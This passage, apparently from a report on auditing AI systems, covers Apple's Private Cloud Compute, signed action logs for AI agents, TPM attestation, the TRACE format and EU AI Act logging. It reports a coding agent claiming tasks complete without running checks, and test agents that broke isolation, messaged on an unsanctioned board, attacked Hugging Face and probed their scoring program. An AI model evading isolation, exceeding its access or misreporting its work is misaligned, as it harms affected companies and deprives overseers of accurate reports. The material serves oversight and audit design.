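
Unless somebody had broken the hardware, a false count could then come only from a program that Apple had published for anyone to inspect. The same method would work for the warehouse robot, whose auditor could study the code that turned a laser scan into 0.4 m. However, Apple uses attestation to decide which servers a phone may trust with data. To support its metrics in this way, Apple would need to sign them and give them to someone outside the company.

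The fourth condition takes the most work, because attestation identifies a program without establishing how it behaves. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, demonstrated this with a small imitation of PCC. Their client accepted a program B if

A(B) = (B's attestation is valid) and (the hash of B is in the log)

They approved two programs that resize photographs. Both passed the check and returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. But the second program also saved a gradient, a set of numbers used to train a neural network, of about 48 KB for each photograph. In the simple network they chose, dividing one part of the gradient by another gives back the input:

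x = (gradient of the weights) / (gradient of the bias)

They used this to recover a 64 × 64 pixel version of each photograph, almost without error. The client rejected the second program when they removed its hash from the log, so the check was working.

The result follows almost directly from the set-up, since Husain and Nguyen approved the intrusive program themselves. They say they have no evidence that Apple trains models on users' photographs. Their imitation also let the program keep data on local storage, and did not model PCC's log filter or the loss of disk keys at restart. A program on PCC would need about 12,000 four-byte metrics per photograph to leak the gradient. The experiment does show that the client's check cannot replace reading the program. Reading it may not be enough either, because a neural network's weights can produce complicated behaviour that the code does not describe.

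### Investigating a harmful summary

Suppose the hospital's email told the patient to stop taking a blood thinner five days before her operation, but the summary told her to continue. She followed the summary and bled heavily during surgery. An investigator could look for this evidence:

| Evidence | Where to find it |
|---|---|
| The original email | The patient's mailbox |
| The summary | Her phone, if she or the phone kept a copy |
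| The software release | The phone's transparency data and the public log |
| The program's instructions | The software Apple published for that release |
| Whether the error happens again | A new request with the same email, if the model hasn't changed |
| The server's copy of the email and summary | Nowhere, because the server deleted them |
| Other patients who received a similar error | Nowhere, unless they come forward |

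The phone's transparency data come from the Apple Intelligence Report, which is listed in the contents of Apple's security guide, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026).

An investigator may be able to reproduce the summary by repeating the request. Dittmar and colleagues reran selected questions over about three months and got the same results each time. They had to disable security protections on a Mac to send their own requests, and the service allowed about 1,000 requests a day per credential. Once Apple replaces the model, though, the investigator may never be able to reproduce the summary, because the research environment provides demonstration models.

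The last row of the table shows the most serious loss. If PCC wrote 10 million summaries a day and one in 100,000 reversed a medical instruction, 100 people a day would receive dangerous advice while response times looked normal. Even after Apple learned of the fault, it could not search old summaries for other victims or warn them individually.

The security firm Trail of Bits raised a related problem in *PCC*, published the week of the 2024 announcement. Restricted logs may prevent engineers from noticing drift, in which users' requests gradually become unlike the model's training data and its answers get worse. Trail of Bits nevertheless called the security design excellent.

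Apple's privacy argument is strong in the patient's case. She has the email and may have the summary, so she doesn't need Apple to keep copies. If Apple kept every email and summary to trace rare errors, its staff, intruders and courts could try to obtain millions of people's medical, financial and family correspondence. Many of those emails come from people who never chose to use Apple's service.

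The case is weaker when the person harmed isn't the user. If PCC adds a false accusation against a neighbour while rewriting a user's message, the neighbour sees only the finished message. The user can delete the original, and Apple has no copy. SimpleMDM, which sells software for managing Apple devices, raises a similar objection for employers, whose administrators can't track or report on staff use of the service or connect it to their security monitoring.

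Apple could regain some ability to audit its servers without keeping anyone's emails. It could regularly send them invented emails with known correct summaries, which would reveal some kinds of drift. The server could also sign a hash of the request, the reply and the software version, and return the signature to the phone. The patient could then prove that the summary was genuine without Apple keeping a copy. Neither measure would help find a past victim who kept no copy.

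### What changed after 2024

Trail of Bits wanted to know which fields the logs contain and how much code Apple would release. Four months later, Apple partly answered these questions by publishing the log filter and the research environment. Trail of Bits also warned that attestation offers users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. The published code doesn't remove this limitation for Apple's own servers.

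PCC now handles more than single questions and answers. The July 2026 contents list recorded by ConductAtlas includes an agent that coordinates tools across several servers, and another that keeps a limited amount of data between requests in a conversation. Not all data in such a conversation is therefore deleted after each reply. The list also includes settings that Apple can change while a server is running. An auditor would need to know these settings because they may change how the same program behaves.

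Approving data in advance limits what can leave a PCC server, but doesn't guarantee that the data are anonymous. Apple Reference Image, introduced in September 2026, authenticates users' photographs by having PCC check and develop the raw image. According to Husain and Nguyen, Apple's privacy notice allows PCC to send sensor identifiers and selected details about the photograph to Apple, but not the raw image. Apple may keep some of this information, such as photo IDs, after the user switches the feature off.

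### Google Cloud and the parties to trust

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that new Apple Intelligence workloads would run on Google Cloud. Until then, PCC had used only servers built around Apple's own chips. The patient's privacy may now depend on these companies:

| Company | Its part | What the user relies on it for |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Approves all PCC software | Not approving a program that keeps or leaks data |
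| Google | Runs the data centre and supplies the Titan security chip | Starting the server with the right software and guarding the hardware |
| Intel | Supplies TDX, which isolates virtual machines | Keeping the rest of the server away from her data |
| NVIDIA | Supplies the graphics processors that run the model | Protecting the data during the computation |
| The relay operator | Forwards encrypted requests | Not giving Apple her internet address |

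*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Google's, Intel's and NVIDIA's parts fit together. It adds that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

Using more suppliers can make some attacks harder. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires the software attestation to rest on at least two roots of trust (hardware used to verify the software) from independent vendors. An attacker would have to defeat all of them to fake the attestation. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC, which should make it harder to add a tampered server unnoticed.

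But the user depends on more chips, firmware and supply chains, as Husain and Nguyen point out. A flaw in NVIDIA's processor might expose data on it even if Google's chip worked perfectly. Physical attacks have already extracted keys from Intel's server TEEs, so Google's control over physical access to the machines is important. Apple says it doesn't rely on these hardware protections alone and requires that outsiders be able to inspect all the software, from the firmware to the application.

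None of the new suppliers can protect users from a harmful release that Apple approves, because Apple alone decides which software its devices trust. Outside inspection of the published programs remains the main defence. According to its support pages, Apple also publishes audit reports on how it provisions PCC servers. Careful provisioning helps keep tampered machines out of the service, but it does not affect whether a summary is correct.

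Apple said in June that the Google Cloud version would gain its full protections gradually during a summer preview, and that details of the research programme would follow later in the year. Apple assigned its most demanding tasks, including those in which the AI uses tools, to these servers. An error there could mislead a patient, or lead the AI to cancel her operation or write to the hospital in her name.

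## Signed action records for AI agents

Suppose the patient whose phone summarised her hospital's email asks an AI agent to move a blood test, and the agent cancels her operation instead. It cancels the operation with a tool call, a structured request that the agent's software passes to another program, here the hospital's booking system. An auditor investigating the mistake needs a record of that call.

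*Agent Flight Recorder* divides such a record into eight fields. For the cancelled operation, they might hold the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Intent | The call the model proposed: cancel booking 89 |
| Policy evaluation | The safety rules that checked the call, their verdicts and their version |
| Human approval | Who approved it, when, and the wording on the screen |
| Execution | The exact request that the booking system received |
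| Effects | The booking system's reply: booking 89 cancelled |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the emails and tool outputs the agent had read |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | The other agent, if any, that asked for the call |

The record lists what the model proposed separately from what the tool was told to do, because software between them can change a request. If the model proposed moving booking 88 and the booking system received an order to cancel booking 89, the fault lies in that software. The wording on the approval screen also matters, because a patient who pressed "yes" under "Move blood test?" did not approve a cancellation.

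Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a test with planted incidents, a text search for checks by safety rules returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant entry. The designers wrote both the incidents and the queries, so the advantage could be smaller in a real investigation.

A log with all eight fields in readable form would contain the patient's name, her medical appointments and perhaps a password for the booking system. Designers of agent records disagree mainly about how to avoid this.

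### Events without content

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often secrets turn up in a coding agent's logs. They used every Copilot agent transcript on one developer's workstation, which covered 45 sessions between April and October 2026. The transcripts contain 102,233 records and 20,577 tool calls.

Strings that look like credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, appeared in 1,326 records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Only 44 of these records were prompts the developer had typed. Another 654 were the agent's own messages, and 628 were instructions it had passed to tools, so the agent was spreading the secrets itself. The number of separate secrets is much smaller. The 208 matches that closely fitted a known token format came from just five tokens.

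The prototype, Soei, reads the same transcripts and writes a ledger of 42,398 events. Each entry contains the event's type, its time, whether it succeeded and a salted hash of any file's location, but no prompts, messages, commands or file contents. A search of the ledger found no credentials, which follows almost directly from the design, because the text in which they appeared isn't kept.

The ledger is 15.2 MB, about a fifth the size of the 76.1 MB of transcripts. (The paper also gives the transcripts' size as 72.6 MB, apparently the same amount in binary megabytes.) The warehouse robot's saving is much larger, since its metrics are 250,000 times smaller than its sensor data. A coding agent's content is mostly text, and more than five months of it would fit on a phone, so privacy and security are better reasons than storage for leaving it out of the ledger.

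Even without content, the ledger can show whether the agent checked its code changes, for instance by running the changed program. Khan and K S estimate that the agent handed back control without doing so in 23.4% of the episodes in which it edited code, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. An episode is the work between one human prompt and the next. The agent also marked 322 tasks as completed after editing files for them. A log of the agent's own reports would list all of these as done, but the ledger shows that in 186 cases the agent had run no check between the last edit and the claim.

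However, Khan and K S needed the content to get these figures right, because their classifier has to read a command to decide whether it is a check. Its first set of rules labelled 42.1% of the episodes unchecked. Khan then inspected the commands in samples of 30 episodes and corrected the mistakes, and the fourth set labelled 25.1% unchecked. The ledger keeps only a label such as "test", so an auditor without the transcripts could not have found those mistakes or applied the better rules. The prototype also doesn't record whether a check passed, so a failed test counts the same as a successful one.

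Soei records both the request for an edit and its result. The agent requested 3,548 edits, of which 40 failed or never finished. A log of requests alone would have shown those 40 as real changes. In the patient's case, such a log would show the operation as cancelled even if the booking system had refused the request.

The protection against tampering is basic because the ledger is only a hash chain on the developer's own machine, though it did expose a single altered entry in a test. The results also come from one developer using one product, so the rates may be quite different elsewhere.

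### Encrypted content and fixed-length hashes

*Agent Flight Recorder*'s design keeps the content but encrypts it. The log holds a short record with the tool's name, the time, a sequence number, the hash of the previous record and a hash of the eight fields. The fields themselves go into a separate encrypted store. The recorder groups events into batches of, say, 100. It derives a key Kₜ for batch t from one master secret, then a key for each event i in the batch:

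Kₜ = KDF(master secret, t)

kₜ,ᵢ = KDF(Kₜ, i)

The key derivation function (KDF) works in only one direction, so nobody can calculate Kₜ from kₜ,ᵢ. The auditor can therefore receive the key for the cancellation without being able to read the patient's other requests. She decrypts the eight fields, hashes them and compares the result with the log.

This selective disclosure depends on the operator's cooperation. If a court orders the operator to hand over Kₜ, whoever receives it can read the whole batch. Erasing a single event is also difficult, because anyone with Kₜ can derive the event's key again after the operator deletes it. The paper advises destroying or replacing the batch's key material instead. But under the paper's formula, anyone with the master secret can regenerate the batch's key, so the operator would have to destroy or replace that secret too.

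The paper states that completeness is not a goal. The recorder intercepts calls to the tools, so an agent that reached the booking system another way would leave no record. Running the interception software in a TEE would let an outsider confirm through remote attestation that nobody had disabled it, but the prototype does not do this.

The recorder publishes one hash per batch of events on a public blockchain, so that outsiders can check the log without agreeing on a witness beforehand. At the prices the paper assumes, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself, or $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. Larger batches cost less but leave more of the log unprotected. With batches of 100, an agent that produces one event a second has up to 100 seconds of its log unprotected at any time.

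Kao (2026), in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, worries that the length of an entry can itself reveal something. In the log of a clinical trial, a very long entry may mean that somebody attached a scan. Every entry in Kao's design therefore has the same length. It contains a fixed number of hashes, one for each part of the event, and a signature over all of them:

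entry = (H(part 1), H(part 2), …, H(part k))

Kao reports that 8 to 12 hashes are enough for most clinical and pharmaceutical work. Kao's company has applied for patents on some implementation details.

With only these entries, an auditor can count the events and check the signatures, but she can't read even the time of an event. To check anything else, she needs the original event, which somebody has to keep elsewhere. An entry is therefore closer to a commitment than to a metrics-only record. The commitment can be weak, because the basic construction doesn't add a random value and readers can therefore guess short answers such as "approved".

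Kao proves a narrower form of non-equivocation than auditors need. The proof shows that two different histories can't end in the same hash, but an operator can still give two auditors different histories with different final hashes.

### Replayable runs and reasoning traces

*NovaFabric* tries to save enough of a run for an investigator to replay it. In one mode, the system feeds the model's stored answers back to the agent instead of asking the model again, because a new answer might differ from the original.

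In ten test scenarios, NovaFabric recorded every model call and every tool call made through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. But it captured an average of only 65% of the kinds of evidence it should have collected, because it did not yet record some types of event. Replay worked without contacting a live model in all ten scenarios, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end, because NovaFabric did not yet supply stored tool responses. Its secrets filter removed all 14 types of planted credential and left nine harmless lookalikes alone. Even a design that aims to keep everything can therefore miss a lot of evidence, and sealing the whole run does not recover it.

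Many models write a reasoning trace, a passage of working text, before they act. *NovaFabric* leaves the model's internal reasoning out of its scope. *Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately excludes it because the trace's format differs between models and versions, the text may contain private information or business secrets, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

These are good reasons not to publish reasoning traces, but weaker reasons to destroy them. The eight fields would show that the agent read the hospital's email and then proposed a cancellation. They might not show whether it confused two bookings or obeyed an instruction hidden in the email. The trace might, though an investigator should treat it as fallible evidence, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Where the provider allows it, an operator could encrypt the prompts and traces,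 put commitments to them in the log, and have an outside party hold the keys until an incident.

### When a record counts as stored

If the power fails just after the agent cancels the operation, the record of the cancellation may be lost from memory before it reaches the disk. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, treats this as a problem of order. If the logger tells the agent to proceed before the record is in permanent storage, a crash between the two events can leave an action without a record. Signing the record or writing it in the background doesn't prevent this.

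Beshane's prototype checks each request against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt includes a durability flag, which shows whether the record should survive a crash. In buffered mode, the logger sets the flag to false and replies without waiting for the record to reach the disk. In the two synchronised modes, it waits for the operating system to confirm that the storage device has the record before setting the flag to true.

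With four requests running at once, the median wait was 0.14 milliseconds in buffered mode and 16 milliseconds in synchronised mode. Throughput fell from about 27,000 requests per second to 242. Much of the 16 milliseconds was queueing, because the logger writes records strictly in order. With one request at a time, the wait was about 4 milliseconds.

Such a wait would barely slow a single agent. A service that checked the actions of thousands of agents might reach the limit of 242 a second, so it could follow HardLog's example and reserve the synchronised mode for actions that are hard to reverse. Beshane's prototype stops if it can't write a record. This avoids gaps in the numbering, but a full disk could halt every agent that depends on the prototype.

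The hospital or the patient's phone could keep the receipt and later request the matching record. But the receipt proves only that the policy check took place and what its result was. To show that the cancellation went through, the log needs a second record with the booking system's reply.

The prototype also can't detect when an operator restores an older, valid copy of the whole log. Beshane built it after the released version of an earlier system failed to reproduce that system's published performance. The new paper gives the source code's fingerprint and the results of 720 test conditions, though all used one simple text-matching policy on one computer.

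The table below shows the approximate overhead of these designs. The tests ran on different machines, and most used invented events, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Design | What someone can read in the log | Where the content is | Time per event | Size per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and K S | Event types, times and outcomes | Only in the original transcripts | 0.07 ms | About 360 bytes |
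| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Tool names, times and hashes | In a separate encrypted store | 0.05 ms | 512 bytes |
| Kao | Only hashes | In the operator's other systems | 0.03 ms | 320 to 448 bytes |
| Beshane | Decisions, hashes and selected details | With whoever sent the request | 0.14 ms, or 16 ms if synchronised | Not reported |

The sizes for Kao assume that each entry has 8 to 12 hashes of 32 bytes and a 64-byte signature. The hashes and signatures for a million entries would then take up less than half a gigabyte. Kao's own estimate is a few gigabytes, which would leave most of the space for other data.

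### Binding a record to a TPM report

Suppose the hospital allows agents to use its booking system only if they run a model it has tested. An operator might secretly switch to a cheaper model and still produce correctly signed records, because the signature shows only which key signed them. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, proposes attaching a TPM's report to each action record:

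1. While the machine starts, it adds measurements of its software to the TPM's registers. One register represents the model.
2. After the agent acts, its software hashes the outcome.
3. An outside checker sends a fresh nonce.
4. The TPM signs the register values together with a value made from the outcome's hash and the nonce.
5. The checker verifies the signature, recomputes the combined value and compares the registers with those of the approved system.

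The signed report, called a quote, therefore covers three things:

quote = Sign(registers, H(outcome), nonce)

Changing the outcome afterwards breaks the match with the quote, and an old quote fails because it contains the wrong nonce. Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Approved state and fresh nonce | Attested | The signature is valid and the registers match |
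| Different value in the model's register | Contested | The signature is valid but the registers don't match |
| Old quote in reply to a new nonce | Expired | The nonce is wrong |
| Forged outcome with a genuine quote | Rejected | The quote covers a different outcome |

All four came out as Sokolov intended, but a program called swtpm imitated the TPM on an ordinary workstation, so no hardware protected the signing key. Sokolov also put an invented value in the register instead of the hash of a model's file, then added another to represent a swapped model. The action record was artificial too, and a small test program took the place of a full checking service. The experiment therefore shows that the steps fit together, but not that a real chip would have caught a real operator using the wrong model.

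The checker separately determines whether the action was authorised. Sokolov is most interested in records that look authorised but come from a contested machine, because an auditor who read only the software's account would find nothing wrong with them.

Even a quote from a real TPM would not prove that the model had produced the outcome, because another program with access to the chip could submit an invented one for signing in step 4. The fourth case detects an outcome swapped after signing, but not one that was already false when the TPM signed it. An auditor can't always check by rerunning the model, since many models choose their words partly at random. Saving the random number generator's state would help, but small differences in processor arithmetic can still change the result.

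Many agents also send their prompts to a model on another company's servers, where the operator's TPM can't measure the model. The model's provider would have to supply its own attestation, as Apple's servers do for phones. An independent checker also has to send the nonce while the agent is working. If no checker is available, a shared clock or a regularly published identifier could replace the nonce.

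### TRACE, a proposed common format

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is intended as a common format for such hardware-backed records. The software company OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation, which announced the contribution in August 2026. The Linux Foundation (2026) lists TRACE's developers as AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. The institute's own announcement, TII (2026), describes Microsoft as a supporter rather than a founding collaborator.

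According to the project's package page, *TRACE v0.1*, a TRACE record combines evidence of several facts in one signed file:

- which policy the agent ran under;
- which hardware environment it ran in;
- how the operator had classified the data it used;
- which tools it called.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) adds that the record identifies the software. TRACE takes its claim format and its division of roles between machine, checker and user from the same internet specifications that Sokolov uses. It takes its method of anchoring records in a public ledger from a draft called SCITT.

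The operator needs a processor that can attest to its own state. Infosecurity Magazine names AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud company's staff can't read it. Such hardware would suit an agent in a data centre better than one on an old office computer. A TRACE record would be only as trustworthy as the processor's attestation key. The TEE.fail attack extracted such keys from Intel servers and recovered signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD servers.

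According to its package page, TRACE is a developer preview, and changes before version 1.0 may break existing software. The reference library was downloaded almost 135,000 times in about ten weeks, but this doesn't show how many organisations use it because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. The date in the page's sample record works out to 23 June 2025, exactly a year before the launch, which is presumably a mistake.

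The hospital could use TRACE to check whether the agent ran the approved software under the approved policy, but the facts listed above would not show which appointment the patient had asked the agent to move.

### The AI Act's logging duty

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after it goes on sale, and oversee its operation. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

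Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period.

As *Agent Flight Recorder* notes, Article 12 doesn't prescribe any cryptographic protection. It also doesn't generally require prompts or reasoning traces, so a metrics-only log might comply if it served the three purposes. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that the Act requires records a stranger can verify. That would be a sensible aim, but it goes beyond the text, and the author makes a tool for signed receipts and so has an interest in the stricter reading.

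The post recommends writing a second checking program that shares no code with the first, so that an auditor needn't trust the maker of the log. It also gives the example of a dispute that arises eighteen months after an agent acts. A provider that kept its logs for only the minimum six months could have deleted them a year earlier.

The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so an agent isn't high-risk just because it acts on its own. An agent that ranks job applicants is generally high-risk, while one that edits website code probably isn't. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

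### What counts could show about the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). Its findings are a good test of how far an investigator could get with a metrics-only record:

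| METR's finding | Would counts be enough? |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board | Yes, if the logger covered the board |
| About 700 of the agents joined the attack | Partly |
| The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers | No |

A count of messages between agents could have raised an alarm early, without anyone reading them. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so even one message broke the rule, and by the end they had exchanged an average of about 58 messages and files each. But a logger that recorded only approved tools might have missed the unapproved board they used. A log of all network connections or system calls would have been more likely to capture the traffic.

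The number of participants depends on what counts as joining. A metrics-only record could show how many agents contacted Hugging Face's systems, but that count might leave out an agent that only advised others and wrongly include one that connected for a harmless reason. An investigator would need the messages and commands to settle such cases.

Motive is the hardest thing to infer from numbers. An agent looking for the answers and an agent curious about the scoring could contact the same machines at the same times, just as two different near misses in the warehouse produced the same distances. The agents' messages and written reasoning could help distinguish the two motives, but they support a finding only about apparent motive, because the reasons an agent writes may differ from what drove its actions.

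OPAQUE used the incident to argue for TRACE. It told Infosecurity Magazine that written policies and sandbox settings don't prove which controls were still in force. OPAQUE sells technology for producing that proof, but its point is fair, and a TRACE record might have shown which policy and software were running. Its chief executive went further, saying that wide adoption of TRACE would let people "prove what [the agents] actually did". That would require every action to pass through software that recorded it, including messages on an unauthorized board.

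The agents' apparent motive affects what the evaluators should fix. Moving the answer files out of reach would remove much of the incentive to search if the agents were trying to get the answers, but they might have searched anyway if they were trying to learn how the scoring worked.
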